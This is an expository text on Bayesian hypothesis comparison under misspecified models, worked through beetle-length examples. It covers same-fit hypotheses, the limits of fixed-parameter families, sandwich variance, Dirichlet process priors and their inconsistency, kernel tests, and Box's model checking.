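The beetle lengths are now given as deviations from 10 millimetres. Hypothesis A is the earlier claim that the population has two equally common varieties, with lengths distributed as N(−2, 1) and N(2, 1). Under hypothesis B, there are three varieties. Three quarters of the beetles belong to a common variety with lengths distributed as N(0, 1), and one eighth belong to each of two rare varieties, with lengths distributed as N(−4, 1) and N(4, 1).

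Both data distributions have mean 0 by symmetry. The variance of a mixture is the variance within the components plus the variance of their means, so it is 1 + 4 = 5 for A and 1 + ¼ × 16 = 5 for B. An agent that represents each hypothesis by its best-fitting Gaussian uses N(0, 5) for both.

The hypotheses differ in their kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the squared variance. They also differ in ways that anyone looking at a plot would notice:

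| | A: two varieties | B: three varieties | Fitted model N(0, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Variance | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Average fourth power | 43 | 91 | 75 |
| Kurtosis | 1.72 | 3.64 | 3 |
| Share of lengths within 1 mm of the mean | 16% | 51% | 35% |
| Divergence from data law to fitted model | 0.172 nats | 0.139 nats | 0 |

For any series of observations x₁, …, xₙ, the agent's likelihood ratio is

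P(data | A) / P(data | B) = ( N(0,5) at x₁ × … × N(0,5) at xₙ ) / ( N(0,5) at x₁ × … × N(0,5) at xₙ ) = 1

The log odds therefore stay at their prior value. An agent that starts with 90 per cent of its belief in B will still have 90 per cent in B after measuring a million beetles, even if A is true and the lengths cluster around two values, with half the beetles near each. This holds for every possible data set, including ones that neither hypothesis could plausibly produce.

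The data themselves are highly informative. An agent that used the true data laws would gain about 0.66 nats per beetle for A if A were true, and about 0.72 for B if B were true. Starting from even odds, it would typically need about seven beetles to reach odds of 100 to 1 for the true hypothesis.

The odds between A and B never change, whereas the odds between two equally wrong hypotheses keep fluctuating indefinitely. A slight change in the distribution that generates the data would also break a tie between equally wrong hypotheses, but hypotheses with the same fit would remain tied under any distribution.

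Having exactly the right likelihood for one of the hypotheses doesn't help either. If we add a hypothesis C, that all beetles belong to a single variety with lengths N(0, 5), the agent's model of C is exactly right, but its models of A and B are identical to it. If C is true, the agent predicts as well as anyone could but never learns that there is only one variety.

A more cautious agent might leave the mean and variance open and estimate them under each hypothesis. The two hypotheses then have the same maximised likelihood and the same number of parameters, so they have the same AIC. If the agent instead averages the likelihood over the same prior for the mean and variance under both hypotheses, the likelihood ratio is again one.

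A Gaussian agent can still learn a lot in other comparisons. Suppose a fourth hypothesis, D, has the data law N(1, 5). The log odds of A over D grow by 0.1 nats per beetle on average, whether the truth is A, B or C, because by the Pythagorean formula we can replace each of these data laws with N(0, 5) when computing the average.

In any family, the agent tends to end up favoring the true hypothesis over every rival with a different fit, as long as it represents the true hypothesis by its unique KL projection, because no such rival's model is then as close to the distribution that generates the data. If the truth is on the agent's list of hypotheses and each likelihood is a KL projection, unlimited data will rule out every rival except those with the same fit as the truth, which the agent cannot tell apart from it.

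### Why a richer family only moves the problem

The agent confuses A and B only because it uses Gaussians. Suppose it instead uses Laplace distributions, which have a sharp central peak and fall off exponentially on each side. A Laplace distribution also has two parameters, but the best fit sets them to the median of the data and the average distance from the median. That distance is 2.02 under A and 1.60 under B, so the fits differ. If A is true, the log odds in its favour grow by about 0.029 nats per beetle, and the agent reaches odds of 100 to 1 after about 160 beetles. An agent that used the true data laws would need far fewer.

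The Laplace agent also cannot tell A from a single variety with lengths N(0, 6.39). It gives both the same fit because each has a median of 0 and an average distance from the median of 2.02. The Gaussian agent can easily tell them apart because their variances are 5 and 6.39.

Adding parameters to the family seems a more promising remedy. If the agent's measurements lie in a bounded range, it can use an exponential family whose sufficient statistics are x, x², x³ and x⁴. Its fits then match the first four moments, so A and B have different fits because their average fourth powers differ. But two other hypotheses that share their first four moments would still have the same fit.

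Suppose a hidden machine tosses five fair coins and counts the heads, but reports only some of the counts. Under the hypothesis "even", it reports a count only if it is even, and under "odd", only if it is odd. The probabilities of the reported counts are

| Reported count | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 1/16 | 0 | 10/16 | 0 | 5/16 | 0 |
| Odd | 0 | 5/16 | 0 | 10/16 | 0 | 1/16 |

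Both distributions have a mean of 2.5, an average square of 7.5, an average cube of 25 and an average fourth power of 90. A person who knew the two data laws could identify the right hypothesis from a single report, because one law produces only even numbers and the other only odd numbers. But an agent whose family matches these four moments has the same best fit under both hypotheses, the ordinary distribution of heads in five tosses, so its odds between them never change.

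The average fifth powers do differ, at 340 and 347.5, so a family that also matched the fifth moment would separate the hypotheses. With six coins in the machine, however, the even and odd counts agree on the first five moments. With n coins they agree on the first n − 1, so a family that matches only the first m moments cannot separate the hypotheses when the machine has more than m coins.

Other statistics have the same limitation as moments. For any k functions of the data and any k + 2 possible outcomes, there is a nonzero change in the outcomes' probabilities that sums to zero and leaves all k averages the same, because these conditions are k + 1 linear equations in k + 2 unknowns. If a distribution gives every one of these outcomes a positive probability, adding a small multiple of the change to it produces one new distribution, and subtracting the same multiple produces another. The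 two new distributions are different, but an exponential family with those k functions as its sufficient statistics fits them identically. For continuous measurements, narrow intervals can replace the outcomes.

Families that are not exponential, such as the Laplace family, need a slightly different argument. Suppose k numbers specify the best fit and vary continuously with the data law. The distributions over k + 2 outcomes form a set of k + 1 dimensions, which contains a small k-dimensional sphere. By the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, any continuous rule that assigns k numbers to each point of this sphere gives some pair of opposite points the same numbers. Those two points are different data laws with the same best fit.

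The argument fails when there are too few outcomes. A coin toss has only two, and one number describes every possible bias, so a one-parameter family can contain every distribution of the data. The argument also doesn't show that any particular list of hypotheses includes two with the same best fit. An agent with ten hypotheses and a two-parameter family may well have ten different best fits. But no fixed, finite number of parameters can guarantee different best fits for every list.

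### How many moments are enough for a mixture

If the agent knows that the data law belongs to some restricted class, a fixed number of averages can be enough. The best-studied case dates from 1894, when the statistician Karl Pearson was studying measurements of crabs from Naples. According to Moitra's *Algorithmic Aspects of Machine Learning* (2015), Pearson expected a Gaussian distribution, but the distribution was not even symmetric, and he suspected that the crabs belonged to two species.

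A mixture of two Gaussians has five free parameters: two means, two variances and one weight. Pearson set the first five moments of such a mixture equal to those of the data and reduced the equations to a polynomial of degree nine, which he solved by hand. When several solutions remained, he chose the one whose sixth moment was closest to that of the crab data.

Kalai, Moitra and Valiant (2010), in *Efficiently Learning Mixtures of Two Arbitrary Gaussians*, proved that the first six moments always identify a mixture of two Gaussians. The difference between the densities of two different mixtures is a weighted sum of at most four Gaussian densities, and they show that such a sum can cross zero at most six times. Some polynomial of degree six or less therefore changes sign at exactly the same points, so that its product with the difference is never negative. The integral of this product is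 positive. It is also a weighted sum of the differences between the mixtures' first six moments, so at least one of those differences is not zero.

In general, a weighted sum of j Gaussian densities with distinct variances crosses zero at most 2(j − 1) times. For two mixtures of k Gaussians each, j is at most 2k, so the same argument gives 4k − 2 moments, or ten for three components and fourteen for four.

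An agent never knows the moments exactly, so it also matters how much they differ. Unless the data distribution is restricted, two distributions can have almost the same moments and very different shapes. Kalai and colleagues give the example of the uniform density between 0 and 1 and a density proportional to |sin(Nx)| on the same interval. For large N, the second density has many narrow peaks, but its low moments are nearly the same as those of the uniform density.

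Kalai and colleagues proved that if the parameters of two suitably scaled mixtures of two Gaussians differ by a small amount ε, then at least one of the first six moments must differ by at least ε⁶⁷. The exponent is so large that the guarantee has little practical value, and they did not try to optimize it. They wanted to rule out exponentially small differences, which would have required an exponential amount of data. *Polynomial Learning of Distribution Families* (2010) extended efficient learning to Gaussian mixtures with any fixed number of components.

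A family that matches six moments therefore leaves no same-fit hypotheses for an agent that is certain the data come from two Gaussians. Without that certainty, some can remain. If the hidden machine has seven coins and a little Gaussian noise is added to its reports, "even" and "odd" each become mixtures of four Gaussians. With seven coins, the first six moments of the counts are the same for both, and adding the same noise to each keeps them equal. An agent that matches six moments therefore cannot tell these two mixtures apart, even though their peaks barely overlap.

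### The width of belief around the best fit

So far the agent has compared fixed models. When it estimates a parameter, the width of its posterior indicates how uncertain the estimate is. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem shows that this width is right in large samples for smooth models that contain the truth. The posterior becomes approximately Gaussian around the maximum likelihood estimate, and an interval that contains 95 per cent of the posterior probability covers the true value in about 95 per cent of samples.

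The theorem relies on an equality that fails when the model is wrong. For a single parameter, let V be the curvature of the expected log loss at its minimum. The more sharply the loss curves, the more precisely the data appear to locate the parameter. Let J be the variance of the score, which is the slope of the log-likelihood of one observation with respect to the parameter. It measures how much individual observations disagree about the direction in which to move the estimate. After n observations,

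variance of the estimate ≈ J / (nV²)

In a correct model J equals V, so the formula reduces to the textbook figure, 1/(nV). In a wrong model J and V can differ by any factor. With several parameters, V and J are matrices and the formula becomes V⁻¹JV⁻¹/n, which statisticians call the sandwich because J sits between two copies of V⁻¹. Huber's 1967 paper already contained it. White showed that the standard tests of hypotheses about parameters are invalid under misspecification, and gave replacements based on the corrected variance. *Models as Approximations I* shows that the sandwich is a limiting case of a bootstrap that resamples whole observations and refits the model each time. It also notes that the sandwich can be less efficient than the textbook figure when the model is correct.

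*The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2012) shows that if the KL projection is unique and the model is smooth, the posterior still becomes Gaussian and centres on the maximum likelihood estimate. But its variance is 1/(nV), without the correction, so the agent's belief has the right centre for estimating the projection and generally the wrong width.

They give an example in which the agent assumes a variance of 1 and estimates only the mean, while the true variance is σ². Here V is 1 and J is σ², so the posterior's standard deviation is 1/√n, while the estimate's actual standard deviation is σ/√n. If σ² is 5, as it is for the beetles, the agent's 95 per cent interval covers the true mean in only about 62 per cent of samples. The coverage falls toward zero as σ² grows and rises toward 100 per cent as σ² shrinks. More data doesn't change the coverage,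 because both standard deviations shrink at the same rate.

David Freedman, who had earlier studied when Bayesian belief fails to converge, doubted that the sandwich correction was worth much. In *On the So-Called “Huber Sandwich Estimator” and “Robust Standard Errors”* (2012), he argues that when a model is nearly correct, the usual error bars are nearly correct too. When the model is seriously wrong, the sandwich may fix the error bars, but the parameter itself is probably meaningless, except perhaps as a description of the data. This objection has little force if the goal is to estimate the average length of a beetle, since the Gaussian fit recovers the average whenever the data have finite variance. It has more force if the goal is to learn how many varieties of beetle there are, because the best-fitting Gaussian can't answer that, however accurate its error bars.

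Suppose the agent estimates both the mean and the variance from 1,000 beetles. Its posterior for the variance centres near 5, with a standard deviation of about 0.22, whether A or B is true. But the estimate's actual standard deviation across samples depends on the kurtosis, and is 0.13 under A and 0.26 under B. The agent's 95 per cent interval therefore covers the true variance in about 99.9 per cent of samples under A and 91 per cent under B. The sandwich correction would bring both figures to about 95 per cent. However, the corrected intervals still centre on the same variance, and the likelihoods of A and B are both N(0, 5), so the odds between the hypotheses remain at their prior value.

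To calculate the correction, the agent must estimate the average fourth power of the deviations, which is 43 under A and 91 under B. The agent could decide between A and B almost at once by comparing its estimate with these values. But the sandwich formula uses the estimate only to set the width of an interval, and Bayes' rule with Gaussian likelihoods doesn't use it at all.

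## From 1973: nonparametric models and what they cost

No fixed list of parameters can distinguish every pair of hypotheses, but an agent can let the list grow with the data. In 1973 the statistician Thomas Ferguson described the Dirichlet process, a prior that covers all probability distributions on a space and that an agent can update with simple arithmetic. Statisticians have since built many nonparametric models on it. Such models can distinguish A from B, the beetle populations with two and three varieties that have the same best Gaussian fit, N(0, 5). But they learn more slowly than a Gaussian model, they still need assumptions about the shape of the data's distribution, and some natural-looking versions converge to a wrong answer.

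### Two bins instead of a bell curve

An agent can tell A from B just by counting. Suppose it records only whether each length falls within 1 millimetre of the mean. The probability of this is about 0.157 under A and 0.512 under B. A beetle inside the range therefore changes the log odds in favour of A by ln(0.157/0.512), or −1.18, and a beetle outside it changes them by ln(0.843/0.488), or 0.547. If A is true, the average change is

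0.157 × (−1.18) + 0.843 × 0.547 ≈ 0.275 nats

Twenty beetles typically add 5.5 nats, so an agent that started from even odds reaches about 245 to 1. If B is true, each beetle adds about 0.338 nats in favour of B. Either way, the agent gets between 40 and 50 per cent of the evidence it would get from the full data laws.

Now suppose the agent divides the lengths at the mean instead. Both populations are symmetric, so half the beetles fall on each side under both A and B, and the odds never change. The agent still can't tell A from B, even though it no longer assumes the lengths are Gaussian.

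Choosing bins means choosing a model, because a histogram with fixed bins is an exponential family whose sufficient statistics are the bin counts. It gives the same fit to any two hypotheses that agree on those counts. Finer bins leave fewer such pairs. Splitting a bin never reduces the binned divergence between two known data laws, and adding cuts at 3 millimetres on either side of the mean raises it here from 0.275 to 0.39 nats. As the bins get finer, it approaches the full 0.66 nats. An agent that knew both data laws would have no reason to stop refining the bins, or to use bins at all.

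### Learning the bins from examples

Usually the agent has only examples. Imagine a museum with one drawer of beetles from a population that has two varieties and another drawer from a population that has three. The agent can estimate each hypothesis's bin probabilities from its drawer. A Dirichlet prior treats the agent's initial opinion as a set of imaginary earlier specimens, with aⱼ of them in bin j and M in total. After n real specimens, nⱼ of them in bin j, the agent predicts

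probability of bin j = (aⱼ + nⱼ) / (M + n)

The agent starts with one imaginary beetle in each of the two bins. If 8 of the 50 beetles in the first drawer lie within 1 millimetre of the mean, its estimate of the probability of that range under A is 9/52, or 0.173. If 26 of the 50 in the second drawer do, the estimate under B is 27/52, or 0.519. Each new beetle inside the range then divides the odds in favour of A by three, and each one outside multiplies them by 1.72.

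Flexibility would not help without the drawers, because something must tie each hypothesis to its own data distribution. If A and B had the same prior over bin probabilities, the likelihood ratio would stay at one, just as it does when they share a prior over the Gaussian's mean and variance.

Ferguson's Dirichlet process applies the formula to every possible set of bins at once. The agent chooses a base distribution, such as a Gaussian, and a weight M. Its prediction after n observations is a weighted average of the base, with weight M/(M + n), and the observed frequencies, with weight n/(M + n). Szabó and van der Vaart describe M as a prior sample size. They also show that the probability of any fixed set can be learned from little data. Its posterior variance is at most 1/(4(1 + M + n)), so with M = 1 and 100 specimens the standard deviation is at most 5 percentage points, whatever distribution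 the data come from.

But the process works poorly as a source of likelihoods, because the observed frequencies put all their weight on the exact values already seen. A new beetle almost never matches one of these to the last decimal, so its density comes entirely from the base distribution. If the two drawers hold equal numbers of beetles and the agent uses the same base and weight for both, every new length gets the same density under A as under B. A new length then gives the agent no evidence about which drawer the beetle belongs to, even if the agent has updated correctly on both.

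### Kernels and mixtures

The cure is to smooth. A kernel density estimate places a small bell curve on each of the n specimens and averages them:

estimated density at x = (1/n) × Σ N(xᵢ, h²) at x

The bandwidth h plays the same role as bin width. If it is too small, the estimate is a row of spikes, and if it is too large, it blurs real features. With unlimited specimens from A, the estimate approaches an equal mixture of N(−2, 1 + h²) and N(2, 1 + h²), whose two peaks merge once h exceeds √3 (about 1.7 millimetres). The estimate converges to the data law if h shrinks to zero as the sample grows, but slowly enough that nh tends to infinity.

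An agent must not score a beetle with an estimate that already includes it, because the spike on that beetle makes its estimated density grow without bound as h shrinks. *Sequential anomaly identification with sampling constraints for composite hypotheses* (Tsopelakos, Fellouris and Milenkovic, 2026) avoids this by scoring each observation with a density built only from earlier ones. The ratio of the estimated likelihood to the true likelihood is then a martingale that starts at one. By Ville's inequality, the chance that this ratio ever exceeds eᵃ is at most e⁻ᵃ, however poor the density estimate is. For example, the estimated likelihood has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever exceeding 100 times the true likelihood.

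A Dirichlet process mixture is the Bayesian counterpart of a kernel estimate. The model first draws a distribution of centres from a Dirichlet process, then draws a centre for each beetle from that distribution, and then draws the beetle's length from a Gaussian around the centre. The repeated values that were a defect in the plain process are useful here, because they let several beetles share a centre and form a cluster.

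The agent has to infer the centres, and it usually does so by simulation. It takes one beetle at a time and reassigns it, at random, either to the centre of another beetle or to a new one. The chance of joining another beetle's centre is proportional to the density that a Gaussian there gives to the length. The chance of a new centre is proportional to M times the average density over the base distribution. After many rounds the assignments resemble draws from the posterior. The predicted density of a new length is then, on average over these draws,

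( M × average Gaussian over the base + sum of the Gaussians around the n centres ) / (M + n)

This looks like a kernel estimate, but the bell curves are centred on inferred points instead of on the specimens, and the agent can also put a prior on their width and learn it.

### When flexible belief finds the data law

Schwartz's theorem of 1965 requires the prior to put weight on every KL neighborhood of the data law, and requires tests that can reject all distributions far from that law. Szabó and van der Vaart show that the first condition alone guarantees that the average of any bounded continuous function of the data approaches its true value. This makes the agent right about smooth summaries of the data, but not necessarily about the density itself, because a density with thousands of narrow spikes can have nearly the same averages as a smooth one.

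Spikes also make the second condition fail in large models. Whatever the data, some density has a spike on every observation and fits far better than the true density. Barron, Schervish and Wasserman (1999), in *The Consistency of Posterior Distributions in Nonparametric Problems*, therefore also required that the prior not put high mass near very rough densities. With that requirement and Schwartz's first condition, belief concentrates on densities that are close to the true one overall. In the same year, Ghosal, Ghosh and Ramamoorthi extended Schwartz's approach to Dirichlet mixtures of Gaussians.

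The refined theorem divides the densities into a manageable set, which may grow with the sample size n, and a remainder. The prior probability of the remainder must shrink exponentially in n, so that its posterior probability stays negligible even if some of its densities fit the data very well. Within the manageable set, the number of densities distinguishable at a given resolution must grow no faster than a small exponential in n, so that tests can still reject the wrong ones. For Gaussian mixtures, both conditions hold if the base distribution has thin tails and the prior makes extremely narrow bell curves extremely improbable. Almost every continuous data distribution then also meets Schwartz's first condition.

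If the true distribution of the data lies outside even the flexible model, Berk's result still holds under suitable conditions on the prior, such as one in Walker (2018).

### A natural prior that converges to the wrong place

A prior can look reasonable and still lead an agent to the wrong distribution. In one of Freedman's counterexamples from 1963, an agent estimates a distribution over the positive integers from data that follow a geometric distribution with parameter ¼. The prior gives positive probability to every neighborhood of that distribution, yet the agent's belief converges to the geometric distribution with parameter ¾. Bayesians tended to reply that nobody would use such a prior.

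Diaconis and Freedman (1986), in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*, answered with a prior that practising Bayesians had proposed. An agent repeatedly measures an unknown quantity θ, with errors that are symmetric around zero but otherwise unknown. Its prior is a standard Gaussian for θ and a symmetrized Dirichlet process with a Cauchy base for the error distribution. For some smooth, symmetric error distributions, the estimate of θ does not converge to the true value. In large samples it is near θ + γ about half the time and near θ − γ the other half, for some fixed γ > 0. The mean or median of the measurements would converge to θ.

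The cause is the defect described above. All the measurements differ, so the updated Dirichlet process takes their densities from its base, and the supposedly nonparametric agent behaves like one that believes the errors are Cauchy. (Pairs of measurements that mirror each other around a candidate θ complicate the formula, but in the failing cases their influence vanishes.) As in the earlier two-peaked example, two wrong locations can then tie for the best Cauchy fit. Let the true θ be 0 and suppose, for simplicity, that the errors are −2 and 2 with equal probability. The average log loss of a candidate θ is, up to a constant,

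H(θ) = ½ ln(1 + (2 − θ)²) + ½ ln(1 + (2 + θ)²)

At the true value this is ln 5, but at θ = ±√3 it is ln 4. Each measurement therefore adds 0.22 nats on average in favour of either wrong value over the right one. The failure remains when Diaconis and Freedman smooth the two-point distribution into a density with three peaks, the tallest at zero.

Schwartz's first condition explains the failure in general terms. Every distribution that a Dirichlet process can produce is discrete, so its KL divergence from a continuous data law is infinite. Although the prior puts positive probability on every neighborhood of the truth defined by comparing averages, it puts none on the KL neighborhoods, which are the ones that matter for likelihoods.

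Several changes repair the estimate. A base with a concave log density, such as a Gaussian, gives the average log loss a single minimum, which by symmetry is the true θ. A Cauchy base also works if the true error density has a single peak. Smoothing the Dirichlet process with a kernel produces densities instead of discrete distributions, which makes Schwartz's condition attainable. For data on the integers, Freedman had already proposed a prior in which the agent freely specifies its opinion about finitely many probabilities and a random rule fills in the rest. The rule assigns each further integer a random fraction of the remaining probability, and the resulting prior is consistent for every data distribution.

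Diaconis and Freedman advise against using nonparametric priors mechanically, because in problems with many parameters "the prior can swamp the data, no matter how much data you have." They recommend inventing data sets, computing the posterior for each, and revising the prior if the result looks absurd. They also prove that a Bayesian's prior is consistent exactly when every other Bayesian, whatever their own prior, expects the two of them to agree eventually about future data. So even someone who denies that there is a true distribution has a reason to care about consistency. *Convergence Rates of Posterior Distributions* suggests that the counterexamples perhaps put too much emphasis on the cases where Bayesian estimation fails. They still show that an agent cannot infer from a prior's breadth alone that it will learn the truth.

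### What flexibility costs in data

In a smooth parametric model that contains the truth, the typical error after n observations shrinks like n^(−1/2), so halving it takes four times as much data. For a density on a line with β continuous derivatives, no method can guarantee a faster rate than n^(−β/(2β + 1)) for all such densities. With β = 2, halving the error takes 5.7 times as much data, and cutting it to a tenth takes 316 times as much instead of 100. Szabó and van der Vaart show that if the data distribution has thin tails, Dirichlet mixtures of Gaussians reach this rate, apart from a logarithmic factor, without the agent having to know β in advance.

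The rate gets worse with the number of measurements per observation, d. To locate a density within a distance ε, the agent must tell apart a number of candidates whose logarithm grows like ε^(−d/β). The evidence available for this grows like nε². Setting the two equal gives an error of about n^(−β/(2β + d)). For β = 2:

| Measurements per beetle | Parameters of a Gaussian | Cells with ten bins per measurement | Data needed to halve the nonparametric error |
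|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 5.7 times as much |
| 2 | 5 | 100 | 8 times |
| 5 | 20 | 100,000 | 23 times |
| 10 | 65 | 10 billion | 128 times |
| 20 | 230 | 10²⁰ | 4,096 times |

For the Gaussian, the last column would read "4 times" in every row. With 20 measurements, a fully flexible agent makes almost no progress unless the density has a simpler structure it can exploit.

Without a smoothness assumption, a test may do little better than ignoring the data, even in one dimension. Suppose an agent wants to test whether data between 0 and 1 are uniform, and the interval is divided into a million pairs of neighbouring cells. Each alternative hypothesis empties one cell of every pair and doubles the density in the other, so it is far from uniform. There are 2 to the power of a million such alternatives. If the agent sees 100 observations, the chance that any two fall in the same pair is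 at most 0.5 per cent. Unless that happens, data from a randomly chosen alternative look exactly like uniform data. For any test, the false alarm rate and the highest miss rate across the alternatives therefore add up to at least 99.5 per cent, compared with 100 per cent for a test that ignores the data. More observations would help against these alternatives, but for any fixed number of observations, dividing the interval into finer cells brings the problem back.

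Szabó and van der Vaart give the general rule that the lowest possible sum of a test's two error rates depends on how close the null hypothesis is to mixtures of the alternatives, rather than to each alternative alone. No test has good power against every departure from a model at once. Hypotheses A and B are easy to separate because there are only two of them and the agent knows which differences to look for.

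### When the wrong small model decides better

A small family can therefore be the better choice even when it is wrong. Suppose an agent wants to know whether beetles are spread evenly along a hedge, which it divides into ten equal sections. In fact they thicken steadily toward one end, and the sections hold 5.5, 6.5, 7.5 and so on up to 14.5 per cent of them. The hypothesis "even" gives each section 10 per cent. For the hypothesis "uneven" the agent needs a model, and we can compare two:

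- The flexible model gives equal prior density to every possible list of ten probabilities, so it contains the truth.
- The coarse model lets only the shares of the two halves vary, with a uniform prior, and treats the sections within each half as equally common. This is false.

After 200 beetles, starting from even odds, the agent with the coarse model favours "uneven" in about 92 per cent of samples. The agent with the flexible model does so in only about a third, and its log odds average roughly −1.8, which is evidence for the wrong hypothesis. The flexible model's best fit gains more over "even", 0.042 nats per beetle against 0.032 for the coarse model. But the flexible model spreads its prior over nine free numbers instead of one, and most settings of those numbers predict the data badly. This penalty grows only like the logarithm of the sample size, so the flexible model catches up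 at about 1,500 beetles. By then, both models give odds beyond 10¹⁹ to 1 for the right answer.

The example favours the coarse model because the beetles' uneven spread happens to make the two halves differ. If the beetles crowded symmetrically into the middle of the hedge, each half would hold 50 per cent. The coarse agent would then slowly become more confident in "even" as the data accumulated, and only the flexible agent would learn that the spread is uneven. Using a small wrong family means assuming in advance where the hypotheses differ. This helps when data are scarce and the assumption is right, but if the assumption is wrong, more data will not correct the error.

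### Comparing all features at once

An agent can also avoid both bins and densities. Arthur Gretton and colleagues developed such a method in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2012). They represent a distribution by its kernel embedding, a function whose value at each point t is the average similarity between t and a random observation. For a Gaussian kernel of width w, the similarity of x and t is exp(−(x − t)²/(2w²)). Two different distributions never have the same embedding under this kernel, so the embedding keeps everything that a finite list of moments can lose. The squared distance between the embeddings of distributions P and Q is

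average similarity within P + average similarity within Q − 2 × average similarity between P and Q

An agent can estimate all three averages from samples. With a kernel width of 1 millimetre, the squared distance between A and B is 0.147. If the agent measures 20 beetles from A, the squared distance from the sample's embedding averages 0.035 to A's embedding and 0.182 to B's, so 20 beetles are usually enough to choose correctly.

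The embedding compares all features but does not weight them equally. For the machine that tosses five coins and reports only even or only odd counts, the squared distance between the two hypotheses is 0.112 with a kernel width of 1. With a width of 3 it is 0.00004, almost 3,000 times smaller, because a wide kernel treats neighbouring counts as nearly the same. An agent with the wide kernel would need about 3,000 reports before the distance between the hypotheses matched the sampling noise, although checking whether a single count is even would identify the correct hypothesis. Unlike the choice of bins, the kernel width does not determine which hypotheses the agent can separate in the limit, but it does affect how many reports the agent needs to separate them. The agent also needs a rule for turning the distance between embeddings into a change of belief, since that distance is not a likelihood.

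### Learning the shape without learning the number of clusters

Fitting a Dirichlet process mixture and counting its clusters does not reliably settle A and B's disagreement about how many varieties there are. Jeffrey Miller and Matthew Harrison showed in 2013 that this method fails even when the data come from a single Gaussian, N(0, 1), and the mixture uses Gaussians with the correct variance of 1. The estimated density converges to the truth, but the posterior probability that the data form one cluster tends to zero when it should tend to one.

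Part of the reason lies in the prior. Under a Dirichlet process with weight M, the prior odds that one particular beetle has its own cluster and the other n − 1 share one, against all n sharing one, are M/(n − 1). Any of the n beetles could be the odd one out, so the combined odds stay close to M as n grows. The data don't correct this, because giving one beetle its own cluster multiplies the likelihood by a factor that averages about one over the beetles, since some fit the separate cluster better and others worse. The odds of a single stray cluster therefore stay near M, and the possibility of larger spurious clusters raises the total odds of an extra cluster. Even before any data, the expected number of clusters grows like M ln n. With M = 1, it is about 7 for 1,000 beetles and 14 for a million.

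A finite mixture with an explicit prior on the number of components avoids this problem if the components have exactly the right shape. Cai, Campbell and Broderick proved in *Finite Mixture Models Do Not Reliably Learn the Number of Components* (2021) that if the components are even slightly misspecified, the posterior probability of any particular finite number of components tends to zero as data accumulate.

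Suppose the lengths within one beetle variety are slightly skewed, and a second Gaussian improves the fit by 0.001 nats per beetle. The penalty for its three extra parameters is about 1.5 ln n nats. After about 14,000 beetles, the improvement exceeds the penalty, and the agent starts to believe in a second variety that does not exist. As the sample grows, the agent adds a third and a fourth, each correcting a smaller error in the shape.

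The agent's predictions of length keep improving while its estimate of the number of varieties gets worse. An agent that compares A and B through their own data laws or through reference specimens avoids this problem, because it doesn't infer the number of varieties from the fitted mixture. For hypotheses about hidden causes, however, the problem limits how much nonparametric models can help, because the data determine the density and many different sets of causes can produce almost the same density.

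### Gaussian and kernel likelihoods compared in 2026

Tsopelakos and colleagues measured how much performance is lost by using a Gaussian model when the data come in two clusters. Their agent monitors two sources, such as sensors, and must decide which of them are anomalous. It can observe only one at a time and stops when the evidence about both is strong enough. A regular source produces Gaussian data with a mean of zero or less, while an anomalous source has a positive mean and may not be Gaussian. In the test, both sources are anomalous. Each draws its data from an equal mixture of two Gaussians with standard deviation 0.25, spaced so that the total variance is 1. The first source has mean 1 and the second has a small mean ε.

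An agent that fits Gaussians uses only the means and variances, so each observation gives it ½ ln(1 + mean²) of evidence against "regular". For ε = 0.1 this is 0.347 nats for the first source and 0.005 for the second. To finish with both at the same time, the agent takes almost 99 per cent of its observations from the second source. An agent that uses kernel density estimates also learns that the data have two peaks, which no regular source would produce. In the long run this adds about 0.69 nats per observation for each source, so the second source is no longer much harder than the first, and the agent takes only about 60 per cent of its observations from it.

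The two sources' data distributions are far from any regular one, but as ε shrinks, the second source's best Gaussian fit approaches a regular Gaussian. At ε = 0 the Gaussian agent would face same-fit hypotheses and never finish. Tsopelakos and colleagues derive the ratio of the two agents' average stopping times in the limit of very small error rates. With their settings, this ratio is about 23 for ε = 0.2, 85 for ε = 0.1 and 335 for ε = 0.05. In their simulations, at small but nonvanishing error rates, the ratio also rose as ε fell, and for each ε it rose as they demanded lower error rates. They find the same unlimited loss when the anomalous data follow a Laplace distribution, which differs from its best-fitting Gaussian by only 0.07 nats per observation.

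These cases suit the kernel estimate because most of the information is in the shape of the distributions rather than their means. Tsopelakos and colleagues also ran a test in which all the data were Gaussian, with ten sources, five observations at a time and error rates of 1 per cent. Among the agents that scored each observation with an estimate from earlier data, the one that fitted Gaussians finished sooner than the one that used kernel estimates.

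In another test, regular sources had densities that never decrease between 0 and 1, and anomalous sources had densities that never increase. An estimator that assumed only this, with no fixed number of parameters, again beat the kernel estimate. An agent that knows something true about the shape of its data's distribution can therefore use fewer observations without assuming a parametric family.

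## From 1980: noticing a wrong model, and what belief in it means

An agent that uses Gaussians has no reason to switch to a flexible model until it notices that the Gaussians are wrong, and it can apply Bayes' rule forever without noticing. In 1980 the statistician George Box proposed that the agent check its model in a separate step, by comparing the data with the model's predictions. This check can expose a wrong model even when the agent has no alternative in mind. It doesn't settle what a belief of 0.9 in a hypothesis means when the agent knows that the hypothesis's model is false. Statisticians and philosophers have given several answers to that question.

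### Why the posterior cannot reveal a wrong model

Bayes' rule only compares the listed models with one another, so any error they all share cancels out. An agent with a single model gives it a posterior of one, whatever the data.

*An Apology for Ecumenism in Statistics* (Box, 1982) gives an example in which three models have posterior probabilities of 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998, so the third seems safe to adopt. But suppose a fourth model, which nobody has thought of, is a thousand times more probable given the data than the other three together. If it had been included, its posterior would have been 0.999 and the third model's about 0.001. The calculation with three models gives no sign that the fourth is missing.

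Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, doubt that it helps to add "none of the above" to the agent's list of models. The agent would have to know how probable the data are if every model it has thought of is wrong. Even if it could work that out, the other models' posterior probabilities would generally change a lot.

### Box's proposal and its successors

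Box counted the prior as part of the model. A model in this sense is a joint distribution of the data and the unknown parameter θ, and it splits into two factors:

P(data, θ) = P(θ | data) × P(data)

The first factor is the posterior. The second is the predictive distribution, which the agent can compute before it has any data by averaging the likelihood over the prior. In *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness* (1980), Box used the posterior for estimation and the predictive distribution for criticising the model. The agent checks the model by adding up the predictive probabilities of all the data sets that are no more probable than the one it observed. A very small total casts doubt on the model.

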